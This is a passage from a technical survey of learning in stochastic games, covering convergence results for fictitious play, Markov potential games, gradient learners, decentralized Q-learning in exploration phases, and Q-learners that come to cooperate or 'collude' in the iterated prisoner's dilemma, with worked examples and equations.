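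The players must know the game, see each other's actions, and update every state at every stage. Updating every state means that states need not recur, but it also makes the rule closer to a computation than to ordinary play. The step sizes must meet the same conditions as in the zero-sum case, and the squares of the belief step sizes must also have a finite sum. Under these conditions the tables converge. Sayin and colleagues show that the beliefs also converge to an equilibrium if each auxiliary game in the limit has at most countably many equilibria. The players' payoffs may differ, as long as any change of action by a player other than the controller alters that player's payoff and the controller's by the same amount.

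The same rule also converges in two-player zero-sum games, so the players do not need to know whether they are partners or opponents. This result does not cover the keep-or-send game, because neither player can reliably reach state 2 alone.

### Control that passes between players

In a game with turn-based controllers, a single player controls the transitions in each state, but that player may differ between states. Board games are a special case. Sayin (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games*, gives a rule that converges in such games even if payoffs are zero-sum in some states and identical in others. The players may also discount the future at different rates, which normally makes a game non-zero-sum even if their stage payoffs are exact opposites.

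The players divide time into epochs of one stage, two stages, three stages and so on, and treat each epoch as a separate finite game. They use smoothed replies and learn separately about the last stage of an epoch, the second-to-last, and each earlier stage. The payoffs in the last stage are just the stage payoffs, which never change, so ordinary smoothed fictitious play converges there. The continuation payoffs for the second-to-last stage are then nearly fixed, so the same argument applies to that stage and then to each earlier one.

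The auxiliary game must remain solvable at each step back, and this relies on the state having a single controller. Suppose Player 1 controls a state with zero-sum payoffs. Player 1's continuation payoff is a function $g(a^1)$ of its own action. Player 2's continuation payoff also depends only on $a^1$, which Player 2 cannot influence. Replacing Player 2's continuation payoff with $-g(a^1)$ therefore does not change Player 2's choices, and it makes the game zero-sum. In a state with shared interests, replacing it with $g(a^1)$ makes the players' payoffs identical.

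The assumptions are that players know the payoffs and transitions, observe all actions, can get from any state to any other, and start and end their epochs together. Sayin notes that synchronizing epochs is a form of coordination and leaves removing this requirement as an open problem. Learning is also slow, since a million stages contain only about 1,400 epochs, each giving one chance to learn the last stage.

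The players' strategies at each fixed number of stages before the end of an epoch approach smoothed equilibrium play for that stage, but the limit is not a stationary equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues' two-state game from the first section fits this framework because only one player has a choice in each state. Working back from the last stage repeats the updates from zero described in that section, so with nearly greedy replies, learning converges to a strategy that cycles as the end of the epoch approaches.

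### Networks of opponents

Zero-sum games can also have many players. In a one-state network game, each player chooses one action, plays it against all its neighbours, and earns the sum of the payoffs. If all players' payoffs always add up to zero, an equilibrium is easy to compute. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023) study when this remains true in games with more than one state, in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*.

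The auxiliary stage games must split into two-player games for every possible set of continuation payoffs. With more than two players, this happens only if the stage payoffs split in the same way and, in each state, a lottery picks one player whose action alone determines the odds of the next state. The lottery can pick only players who are neighbours of all the others, because the next state affects everyone's payoffs. If there is no such player, the players' actions cannot affect the transitions.

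Even then, Park and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the network contains a triangle or a chain of four players. The proof for the triangle starts from any two-player game with arbitrary payoffs in which the players take turns, and adds a third player who never has a choice and whose payoff makes the total zero. The three-player game is zero-sum but as hard to solve as the original.

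The only connected networks without a triangle or such a chain are stars, in which one central player faces all the others. Park and colleagues show that fictitious play converges to a stationary equilibrium on stars. With more than two players, only the centre of a star is linked to everyone, so the centre must be the sole controller of the state. This excludes their own example of an attacker facing many users. Its payoffs form a star, but the users' choices change the state, so the users must be linked to each other. With two or more users, the network then contains a triangle.

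### Markov potential games and gradient learners

A Markov potential game has a function $\Phi_s(\pi)$ of the starting state $s$ and all players' strategies $\pi$ such that, when any one player changes its stationary strategy, its expected discounted payoff changes by exactly as much as $\Phi_s$. Identical-interest games are a special case, with the common payoff as the potential. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) shows that Markov potential games always have an equilibrium in which no player randomises.

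The condition concerns long-run payoffs, so looking at each state separately can mislead. In one example, Player A earns 2 in state 0 and Player B earns 2 in state 1, whatever they do, and the state changes only when their actions differ. Each state alone is a potential game, but the players want to be in different states, so they are in effect playing matching pennies. The whole game has no deterministic equilibrium and therefore no potential. In another example, the players first play a zero-sum game and then each receives the other's payoff, scaled up to offset the discount, so their interests coincide over the two stages. A game meets the condition if each state is a potential game and the players' actions do not affect the transitions.

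The learners in this work do not make greedy replies. Each player moves its action probabilities a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff:

$$\pi^i \leftarrow \text{Proj}\Big(\pi^i + \eta\,\frac{\partial V^i}{\partial \pi^i}\Big),$$

where $V^i$ is its expected discounted payoff, $\eta$ is the step size, and Proj returns the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. In a potential game $V^i$ and $\Phi$ have the same derivative with respect to $\pi^i$. When all players take such steps at once, they therefore carry out a single gradient ascent on $\Phi$, though none of them knows it. If the steps are small enough, $\Phi$ never falls.

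Gradient ascent stops where no small change helps. Leonardos and colleagues show that at such a point no large change by a single player helps either, provided play can start in every state. In the example with states A, B and C, a player who sometimes starts in B soon learns to go on to C, and then stepping out of A becomes worthwhile. The lack of concavity that worried Baudin and Laraki is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems. The bound on the number of steps needed to come within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium is

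$$\frac{16\,n\,\gamma\,D^2\,|S|\,m\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\epsilon^2},$$

for $n$ players with at most $m$ actions each, $|S|$ states, and payoffs between −1 and 1. Here $D$ is the largest possible ratio between how often play visits a state and how often it starts there. The bound is for exact gradients, and it guarantees only that one of the strategies along the way is close to equilibrium, not necessarily the last. With gradients estimated from play, the number of steps grows like $1/\epsilon^6$.

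For the keep-or-send game, with payoffs divided by 3 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the bound is about 90 million steps for $\epsilon = 0.1$. With the theorem's step size, players who start out equally likely to keep or send reach the better equilibrium in fewer than 1,000 steps. If both start out sending less than 23% of the time, they reach the worse equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues state that their result does not guarantee reaching the maximum of the potential.

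A gradient learner also learns slowly in states it seldom visits, because the gradient is proportional to the share of time spent in each state. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, remove this factor from the update. Their bound still grows like $1/\epsilon^2$ but no longer depends explicitly on the number of states. With sampled play and payoffs approximated by linear functions, the method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^5$ samples. They also show that an optimistic version, in which each step extrapolates from the last, reaches equilibrium both in two-player zero-sum games and in games with identical interests. Like the two-speed rule, it can be run without knowing which kind of game is being played.

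Recent work relaxes assumptions about the potential and about what players can observe. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies games in which the potential matches each player's incentives only to within an error $\alpha$, and players observe only their own costs. It measures success by Nash regret, the average over a run of the most that any player could have gained by deviating alone, and covers both repeated episodes and one uninterrupted run. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies players who cannot see the full state, in games with decoupled dynamics, a restriction close to Etesami's independent chains. The payoff-only result of Donmez and colleagues for identical interests does not need this restriction but relies on quasi-monotonicity.

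## Keeping policies still while others learn

The gradient learners of the previous section all update their policies at once, and only the potential that links their payoffs keeps these updates from working against each other. Players without a potential can instead keep their policies fixed while they learn. If everyone does this for long enough, the single-agent guarantee for Q-learning applies, and each player can learn a good reply before anyone changes policy.

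Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, built a payoff-only rule on this idea. They call a stretch of fixed play an exploration phase. Each player has a baseline policy (another word for a stationary strategy) that picks one action in each state without randomising. In one phase, each player does the following:

1. For $T$ stages, it takes its baseline action with probability $1-\rho$ and a uniformly random action with probability $\rho$.
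2. Meanwhile it runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions, with step sizes that start afresh in every phase.
3. At the end it checks its baseline policy. The policy passes if, in every state, the estimate for its action is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the highest estimate.
4. If the policy passes, the player keeps it. If not, the player still keeps it with probability $\lambda$, called inertia, and otherwise switches to a random policy among those that pass.

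All players start and end their phases together.

### Four phases of the keep-or-send game

In the keep-or-send game of the previous section, both players always earn the same, and they reach the good state reliably only if both send. Neither has a choice in state 2, so a baseline policy is either "keep" or "send". Let $\gamma = 3/4$, $\rho = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, and suppose the phases are long enough for accurate estimates. If the partner's baseline is to send, sending is worth 7.98 and keeping 6.27, but if the partner's baseline is to keep, sending is worth 4.54 and keeping 5.34.

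| Phase | Player 1 | Player 2 | Policies that fail the check | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | send | both | both switch |
| 2 | send | keep | both | only Player 2 switches |
| 3 | send | send | neither | nobody switches |
| 4 | send | send | neither | nobody switches |

After phase 1, each player has found the right reply to the partner it has just faced, but because both switch, they swap policies and still mismatch. Without inertia, this would happen after every phase. With $\lambda = 0.5$, there is a one-half chance after each mismatched phase that exactly one player switches, and either player's switch leads to an equilibrium, so the chance that they still mismatch after ten phases is 1 in 1,024. Which equilibrium they reach depends on chance. If only Player 1 had switched after phase 2, both would have kept from then on, which is the worse equilibrium.

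The tolerance $\delta$ must be smaller than the smallest gap between two unequal action values that a player could face against partners who do not randomise. Here that gap is 1. With $\delta = 2$, both players would accept the mismatch, in which state 1 is worth only 2.25. A player who does not know the game cannot calculate this limit or the similar limit on $\rho$.

### Weakly acyclic games

Arslan and Yüksel's theorem covers weakly acyclic games. In these games, players starting from any set of deterministic policies, one per player, can reach an equilibrium in deterministic policies by switching one at a time, each to a best reply that strictly improves its payoff. Some sequences of best replies may cycle, as long as another sequence leads from each cycle to an equilibrium. Games with identical interests and Markov potential games are weakly acyclic.

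Suppose first that players always know their exact best replies. Let $L$ be the largest number of switches needed to reach an equilibrium from any starting point. In any $L$ phases, there is a probability of at least some $p > 0$ that the right players switch in the right order while inertia keeps the others still. Once the players reach an equilibrium, every policy is a best reply and nobody switches again. The probability of still being outside equilibrium after $nL$ phases is therefore at most $(1-p)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

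Real learners sometimes misjudge their replies. If the estimates are accurate throughout a block of $L$ phases with probability at least $1-e$, and $P_n$ is the probability of being at equilibrium after $n$ blocks, then

$$P_{n+1} \ge (1-e)\big(P_n + p\,(1-P_n)\big),$$

so in the long run $P_n$ is at least about $(1-e)p/(e + (1-e)p)$. In the keep-or-send example $p = 1/2$, and an error rate of 1% per block gives 98%. If $p$ were 0.01, the same error rate would guarantee only 50%. Errors must be rare compared with the chance of finding the way to equilibrium. Arslan and Yüksel show that long enough phases make the probability of equilibrium as close to 1 as desired, and that play settles at an equilibrium with probability one if the phases lengthen fast enough. Some sequence of joint actions must also be able to lead from any state to any other.

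Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic, because best replies lead from heads–heads to heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads and back again. None of the four pairs is an equilibrium, so players who follow this rule keep cycling however long their phases are. The original two-state game of the first section is not weakly acyclic for the same reason. Donmez and colleagues criticise the restriction to pure strategies on these grounds, particularly for zero-sum games. Some zero-sum games are weakly acyclic, though, including the zero-sum version of the two-state game, where best replies lead from every starting point to the equilibrium in which Player 1 keeps and Player 2 sends.

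Arslan and Yüksel tested the rule on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 2 while its partner loses 1. The state indicates whether both cooperated in the last stage, but is wrong 30% of the time. The game has two deterministic equilibria. In one, players cooperate when the state indicates cooperation and defect otherwise, and in the other they always defect. The table gives the share of 1,000 policy updates at which the players were at either equilibrium, averaged over all 16 starting points.

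| Stages per phase | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an equilibrium | 26% | 53% | 78% | 93% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Phases of 1,000 stages were enough for the learners to reach an equilibrium, but not always the one they would have reached with exact best replies. Their policies matched those of a parallel run with exact best replies only 69% of the time, compared with 97% when phases lasted 50,000 stages.

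A variant of the rule covers more games. During each phase, the player also estimates the value of one randomly chosen alternative policy, and may switch to it if it is better than the current one, even if it is not the best. This lets players leave some cycles of best replies, but requires a second table of estimates. Neither version guarantees a good equilibrium. For players with shared interests, *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives a modified algorithm that reaches the best joint policy with high probability.

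### Phases that do not line up

If Player 2 changes its policy halfway through Player 1's phase, Player 1's estimates mix data from two different opponent policies. Shrinking step sizes make this worse, because they give old data a large weight. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each player choose its own phase lengths and uses a constant step size instead.

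The players must still agree on a common $T$ and $R$ such that every phase lasts between $T$ and $RT$ stages, so that a player with short phases cannot keep disrupting one with long phases. The proof groups the stages at which players may switch policies into active periods, separated by quiet stretches of at least $T/N$ stages for $N$ players. The quiet stretches are long enough for players to correct their estimates, and each player has at most $R+1$ chances to switch in an active period. Inertia gives a positive probability that only the player whose switch leads toward equilibrium changes policy. Because a constant step size never removes the noise, the theorem guarantees equilibrium with high probability at any late stage, but it does not guarantee that play stays there permanently.

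Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a game with two players, two states and two actions. In one state the players should choose the same action, and in the other they should choose different actions to move to the first. Phase lengths varied at random between 5,000 and 15,000 stages. The share of the 500 runs at equilibrium rose from 26% at the start to 62% after 10,000 stages and 98% after 40,000.

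The guarantee is far weaker than this result. With the simulation's inertia of 0.2 and $R = 3$, the proof's lower bound on the chance of moving to equilibrium is $0.2^{16}$, or about 7 in a trillion. For the proof to guarantee 98%, harmful learning errors would have to be rarer than about one in seven trillion. The players in the simulation did not need such accuracy, because a single switch by either of them is enough to reach equilibrium.

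### Changing only when dissatisfied

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, keep only one part of the rule, that a satisficing player never changes a policy within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply. A dissatisfied player may switch to any policy, including one chosen at random, and policies may randomise over actions.

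In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads, and Player 1 wins when the coins match. Only Player 2 is dissatisfied, and it happens to switch to showing heads 40% of the time. Player 1 would now do better with tails, and Player 2 would do better showing tails every time. Since both are dissatisfied, both can change policy, and they may switch at the same time to showing heads 50% of the time. This is an equilibrium, so they stay there. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that such a path to equilibrium exists from every starting point in every two-player stochastic game.

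They prove the same for symmetric games with any number of players. In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions and discount factor, and the payoffs and transitions depend on who does what only in the obvious way, so that if two players swap actions, they swap payoffs. Players with identical policies are then either all satisfied or all dissatisfied. The proof starts with one player, together with any others who share its policy, and enlarges this group step by step:

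- If the group is satisfied but someone outside it is not, the dissatisfied outsider copies the group's policy.
- If the group is dissatisfied, all its members copy the policy of someone outside it.

The process stops when it reaches an equilibrium or when all players have the same policy and all are dissatisfied. In the second case, they can jump to any equilibrium in one step.

No player has to know this plan, because random search follows it by chance with positive probability. For symmetric games, Yongacoglu and colleagues give a learning rule that combines exploration phases with random search over a finite grid of policies, and prove that it leads to an approximate equilibrium with high probability. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) restates the path results and adds that decentralised learners can use them.

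The search could take impractically long. With five states, three actions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, each player has about 1.25 billion policies. A theorem that relies on players finding the right policies by chance therefore mainly shows that satisficing does not rule out equilibrium in these games.

### One slow player and one fast player

Players can also keep moving if one of them moves so slowly that the other can treat it as fixed. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, do this for two-player zero-sum stochastic games. Each stage has a probability of at least $\zeta$ of ending the episode. After each episode, a player with strategy parameters $x$ and total payoff $R$ updates

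$$x \leftarrow \text{Proj}\Big(x + \eta\,R \sum_t \nabla_x \log \pi_x(a_t|s_t)\Big),$$

which makes the actions it has just taken more likely if the payoff was positive and less likely if it was negative. On average this is a step up the gradient of its expected payoff. The player uses only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. Both players also explore at a small fixed rate.

If both players take equally large steps in matching pennies, their strategies circle the equilibrium. In a one-state game, the averages of their strategies still approach equilibrium, but the argument for this fails with several states because payoffs are no longer linear in a player's strategy.

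Suppose Player 1 learns slowly and shows heads with probability $p$. Player 2 has time to find its best reply, so Player 1 loses $|2p-1|$ per round on average. That loss depends only on Player 1's strategy, and reducing it step by step leads Player 1 to $p = 1/2$. The same reasoning works in stochastic games because, as in Markov potential games, a strategy that no small change improves is close to a best reply if play starts often enough in the states that matter.

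For accuracy $\epsilon$, the slow player's step size is of order $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's $\epsilon^6$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the slow player's steps are about 30,000 times smaller. With at most $m$ actions per player, $|S|$ states and a coefficient $C$ that measures how hard some states are to reach, the bound on the number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{m^{10.75}\,|S|^{1.25}\,C^{17.5}}{\epsilon^{12.5}\,\zeta^{48.5}}.$$

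For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 1/4$, the denominator alone contributes a factor of about $5 \times 10^{41}$. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents. The result matters because it was the first finite bound for independent policy gradient in such games, but it does not predict practical learning times.

The guarantee also covers only the slow player, whose strategy in a randomly chosen episode is on average within $\epsilon$ of the best it could guarantee itself. The fast player's strategy may be easy to exploit, because a good reply to the slow player need not be a good strategy in itself. In matching pennies, always showing tails is a best reply to an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability, but an opponent who notices can win every round. Finding a safe strategy for the fast player requires a second run with the roles reversed.

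### Coordination under another name

Agreed phases and agreed speeds look like the coordination that independent learners are supposed to do without. Ozdaglar and colleagues regard most such schemes as ways of computing an equilibrium, not as something self-interested players would do naturally. Daskalakis and colleagues concede that agreed speeds are a form of coordination, and leave open whether a "strongly independent" method, in which players have no separate roles, can have similar guarantees. They suggest the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and uses it for the real step. This method converged in their experiments with equal step sizes, even though the condition that usually guarantees convergence did not hold. Ding and colleagues later proved guarantees for a related approach, the optimistic method described in the previous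 section.

Learning in phases requires less agreement than learning at unequal speeds, since all players follow the same rule and none has to accept a particular role. The unsynchronised version also removes the common clock, so players need only share a range of phase lengths, much as players in two-speed fictitious play share a step-size convention. Removing the remaining coordination may require a different rule. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, objects that coordinated exploration phases need communication, and proposes a rule for one-state games that does not use them. Each time a player takes an action, it becomes more likely to take that action again, but the increase is smaller if the payoff is below a slowly changing average of past payoffs. Part A describes long-run behaviour in general non-zero-sum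 games with positive payoffs, and a second part covers weakly acyclic ones.

Holding policies still is a reasonable convention in the weakly acyclic games where players want to coordinate, but it exposes a player to losses against an opponent who has not agreed to it. When players share interests, one who keeps a poor policy until the phase ends loses some payoff, but its partner's learning benefits both of them. In matching pennies, a player who holds a baseline of heads with $\rho = 0.1$ shows heads 95% of the time, and an opponent who adapts during the phase can win 0.9 per round.

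## Independent Q-learning without any belief about others

The rules in the last few sections partly protect players from each other's learning, with features such as a belief about the opponent, two speeds of adjustment, or long phases of fixed play. The independent Q-learner of the second section has none of these. In a repeated game with one state, the continuation payoff in each of its updates is $\gamma$ times its own highest estimate. The exploration rate and the step size $\beta$ are usually constant. Two such learners reach equilibrium in some games and cycle forever in others. In the prisoner's dilemma they can cooperate for long periods, although each would earn more by defecting.

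### Small crossings, large jumps

In the earlier example, a greedy player with two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1 goes from taking an action 95% of the time to 5% as soon as the other looks better. A smoothed reply changes far less. With a temperature of 0.5 and estimates of 3.51 and 3.50 for the two actions, lowering the first estimate by 0.02 reduces the probability of the first action only from 50.5% to 49.5%.

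The jump also changes which action the player learns more about. An action's estimate changes only when the player takes that action, so the preferred action's estimate gets 19 updates for every one the other gets. The less-updated estimate can therefore reflect how the opponent behaved long ago.

### The prisoner's dilemma in linear pieces

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study a version in which each of two players has 2 and either puts it into a common pool (cooperates) or keeps it (defects). The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With $g = 1.8$, the payoffs are

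| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns $2 - g = 0.2$ more whatever the other player does.

When the step size is very small, the noise averages out and the estimates follow their expected change. Write $p = \varepsilon/2$ for the probability of the action a player does not prefer, and measure time in units of $1/\beta$ rounds. While both players prefer to cooperate, each player's estimates follow

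$$\frac{d\hat Q_C}{dt} = (1-p)\big[g(2-p) - (1-\gamma)\hat Q_C\big], \qquad \frac{d\hat Q_D}{dt} = p\big[2 + g(1-p) + \gamma \hat Q_C - \hat Q_D\big].$$

The factors in front are how often the player takes each action. The first terms in the brackets are what each action earns against a partner who cooperates with probability $1-p$. While both prefer to defect, the equations become

$$\frac{d\hat Q_C}{dt} = p\big[g(1+p) + \gamma \hat Q_D - \hat Q_C\big], \qquad \frac{d\hat Q_D}{dt} = (1-p)\big[2 + gp - (1-\gamma)\hat Q_D\big].$$

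Two more sets cover the cases where the players' preferences differ. Each set is linear, and the system switches between them whenever a player's two estimates cross. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the equations give these targets and speeds:

| Both prefer to | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | moves to 3.51 at speed 0.95 | moves to 3.71 at speed 0.05 |
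| defect | moves to 1.89 at speed 0.05 | moves to 2.09 at speed 0.95 |

Mutual cooperation cannot last, because the estimate for defecting slowly rises above 3.51. Mutual defection lasts only if the estimate for cooperating is already below about 2.1. Otherwise the estimate for defecting falls below the estimate for cooperating within a few rounds.

Suppose $\beta = 0.05$, both estimates are 3.51, and both players defect for two rounds. Each earns 2 per round, so the estimate for defecting drops to 3.36. The estimate for cooperating stays at 3.51 because neither player cooperated in those rounds, so both go back to cooperating. The estimate for defecting now recovers only through exploration. Getting back to 3.51 takes about 11 exploratory tries, or about 215 rounds.

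### Which two-action games settle

Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009), in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning*, modelled exploration-greedy learners in continuous time. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, used the same equations to classify all games with two players, two actions each and no tied payoffs. They sort the games by their equilibria, and then by whether some outcome pays both players more than equilibrium does. (In games with two equilibria without randomisation, the comparison is with the one each player likes less.)

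| Equilibria | No outcome is better for both | Some outcome is better for both |
|---|---|---|
| Only a random one | Matching pennies: converges | "Spoiled child": never settles |
| Two without randomising | Bach or Stravinsky: converges to one of them | Chicken: may cycle |
| At least one player has a dominant action | Deadlock: converges | Prisoner's dilemma: may cycle |

"Converges" means that the share of time each player spends on each action, measured over short periods, approaches a fixed value. In matching pennies the players keep switching actions, but exploration brings each player's two estimates slightly closer together in each cycle, and the shares approach one half.

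In the right-hand column, the outcome that both players prefer raises their estimates above the equilibrium level, and then one player gains by deviating from that outcome. In spoiled child, a parent chooses to spoil or punish and a child chooses to behave or misbehave. Spoiling a well-behaved child gives the parent a payoff of 1 and the child a payoff of 2, compared with 2/3 and 1.5 at equilibrium. But a spoiled child does better by misbehaving, a parent does better by punishing a child who misbehaves, and the cycle starts again. The pattern repeats with a regular period, unlike Shapley's cycle under fictitious play, where each run is longer than the last.

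Wunder and colleagues describe the prisoner's dilemma cycle in four phases, using payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner:

1. Both players cooperate, and exploration slowly raises their estimates for defecting.
2. One player, say Player 1, switches to defecting, and both of Player 2's estimates fall.
3. Both players' estimates are now nearly tied. Play alternates between mutual cooperation and defection by one player, and Player 2's estimates keep falling.
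4. Player 2's estimates are so low that defecting looks better to it whatever Player 1 does. It defects, which brings Player 1's estimates down.

Both players then usually return to cooperating, but if the fourth phase lasts too long, they stay in mutual defection. Their formula for the level at which this happens gives about 1.21 for $\gamma = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, slightly above the 1.15 that mutual defection yields with exploration. In a run with these settings, the players' payoffs averaged about 2.75 and 2.45, while learners that followed the gradient of their payoffs ended in mutual defection and received 1. In chicken, learners that cycled averaged at least 5.7, compared with 3.3 at the random equilibrium.

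Players cooperate more when they explore less. The first phase lasts for a time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so as exploration shrinks they cooperate almost always. The published proofs are sketches. The analysis also generally assumes that estimates start at the highest possible values, which favours cooperation. Players who start with low estimates go straight to mutual defection.

### Cooperation from a wrong estimate

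Banchio and Mantegazza find an exact solution for players who start with identical estimates. As the step size shrinks, the cycle shrinks to a point where a player's two estimates are tied at some value $q$ and both players switch back and forth infinitely often. Let $w$ be the share of time in which they prefer to cooperate. With the numbers from the table, the two estimates stay still if

$$0.95\,w\,(3.51 - q) + 0.05\,(1-w)(1.89 - q) = 0,$$
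$$0.05\,w\,(3.71 - q) + 0.95\,(1-w)(2.09 - q) = 0.$$

The solution is $q \approx 3.509$ and $w \approx 0.993$, so the players prefer cooperation 99.3% of the time. For $g = 1.5$ the share is 97%, and for $g = 1.2$ it is 86%. The discount factor does not affect these shares, because it only multiplies the tied estimates by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The players cooperate because they underestimate the payoff from defecting. Against a partner who behaves this way, cooperating earns 3.50 per round and defecting earns 3.70, but each player estimates both at 3.51. The estimate for defecting is too low because about one in eight of a player's defections happen during the brief periods when its partner is also defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two players' errors spontaneous coupling.

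The tied point exists only if the exploration rate is below

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

For $g = 1.8$ this is two thirds, far more than anyone would normally use, so only players who act mostly at random are certain to learn to defect. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the tied point disappears when $g$ is below about 1.105. This agrees with their simulations of 100,000 rounds, which used $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and high starting estimates. The learners settled on mutual defection only when $g$ was low, and cooperated in irregular cycles at higher values.

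Real learners never have exactly equal estimates, and without that symmetry the point disappears. In this example, both players' estimates must be above about 3.72 to stay tied whatever the other prefers. Neither action earns that much on average, so the tied estimates fall until one tie breaks and one player starts to defect before the other. The resulting paths are chaotic. Banchio and Mantegazza started the equations from two nearly identical points, and the distance between the paths grew by 20 orders of magnitude. Such paths are unpredictable over long periods, but their averages are stable. In one run, both players' estimates for the two actions were almost equal more than 90% of the time, and the share of cooperation in the discrete simulations was close to the value given by the formula for equal starts.

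The cooperation depends on the unequal speeds. If both estimates changed at the same rate, the difference between them would obey

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\hat Q_D - \hat Q_C\big) = (2 - g) - \big(\hat Q_D - \hat Q_C\big),$$

whatever the partner did, and it would settle at $2-g$, its true value. Banchio and Mantegazza prove a general version of this. If opponents keep trying all their actions, a learner with equal speeds learns its dominant action. One way to equalise the speeds is to tell the player after each round what its other action would have earned. Another is to divide each step by the probability of the action, as individual Q-learning with smoothed replies does.

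### Remembering the last round

The learners so far cannot respond to the other player's last action, so neither can reward cooperation or punish defection. If each player remembers the last round, the repeated game becomes a stochastic game with four states, one for each pair of previous actions. Always defecting is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, who first posted their paper in 2023, study exploration-greedy Q-learning in this game. Four rules matter:

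| Rule | After both defected | After both cooperated | After a mismatch | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | yes |
| Lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect | no |
| Grim trigger | defect | cooperate | defect | yes |
| Pavlov | cooperate | cooperate | defect | yes |

The Pavlov rule repeats an action after a good outcome and switches after a bad one. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector repeats and the cooperator switches, so both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. With $g = 1.8$, a player who defects against Pavlov gains 0.2 now and loses 1.6 in the next round, when both defect. The rule is therefore an equilibrium if $\gamma$ is above $0.2/1.6 = 0.125$ and exploration is low enough.

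Their theorem without exploration shows how two players who start by always defecting can still end up at Pavlov. The players share one table of estimates, so they act alike in every state. The starting estimates must be optimistic, meaning higher than always defecting would justify. With $g = 1.8$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, permanent mutual defection is worth 5, permanent mutual cooperation 9, and alternating between the two, starting with defection, 6.5. The theorem requires the estimate for cooperating to lie between 5 and 6.5 after mutual defection, and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual cooperation. The second estimate must also be higher than the estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

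Suppose the estimates after mutual defection are 6 for cooperating and 6.2 for defecting, the estimates after mutual cooperation are 7 for cooperating and 7.5 for defecting, and the step size is 0.1.

| Rounds | What both players do | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | defect | After mutual defection, the estimate for defecting falls from 6.2 to 5.98, below the 6 for cooperating |
| 6–13 | cooperate and defect in turn (lose-shift) | After mutual cooperation, the estimate for defecting falls from 7.5 to 6.94, below the 7 for cooperating |
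| 14 onwards | cooperate (Pavlov) | After mutual cooperation, the estimate for cooperating rises from 7 towards 9 |

In each phase the players try the action with the highest estimate, find that it yields less than they expected, and switch to an alternative whose high estimate they have not yet tested. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started below 5, they would never stop defecting. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started below 6.5, they would alternate forever between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

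Bertrand and colleagues suggest obtaining optimistic estimates by first training the table with both players acting completely at random. This gives 7.05 for cooperating and 7.25 for defecting in every state. The theorem requires the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection to be below 6.5. These values violate that requirement, but the same calculation still reaches Pavlov after nine rounds, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

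With exploration, the result holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if exploration is low enough for Pavlov to be an equilibrium and the step size satisfies

$$\beta \le K\,\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\delta)}$$

for some constant $K$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability of the non-greedy action, so it corresponds to half the exploration rate used above. The players then reach a cooperative rule in a number of rounds of order $1/\beta$. Small steps help because one exploratory move shifts an estimate by an amount proportional to $\beta$, so the learners can absorb a number of such moves proportional to $1/\beta$ without changing course. The theorem counts lose-shift as cooperative as well as Pavlov, although lose-shift players defect every other round, and it does not say how long the players stay there.

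In simulations with $g = 1.8$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, using 100 runs of 2,000 rounds per setting, small values of $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ led to cooperation with high probability. There was no cooperation at $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

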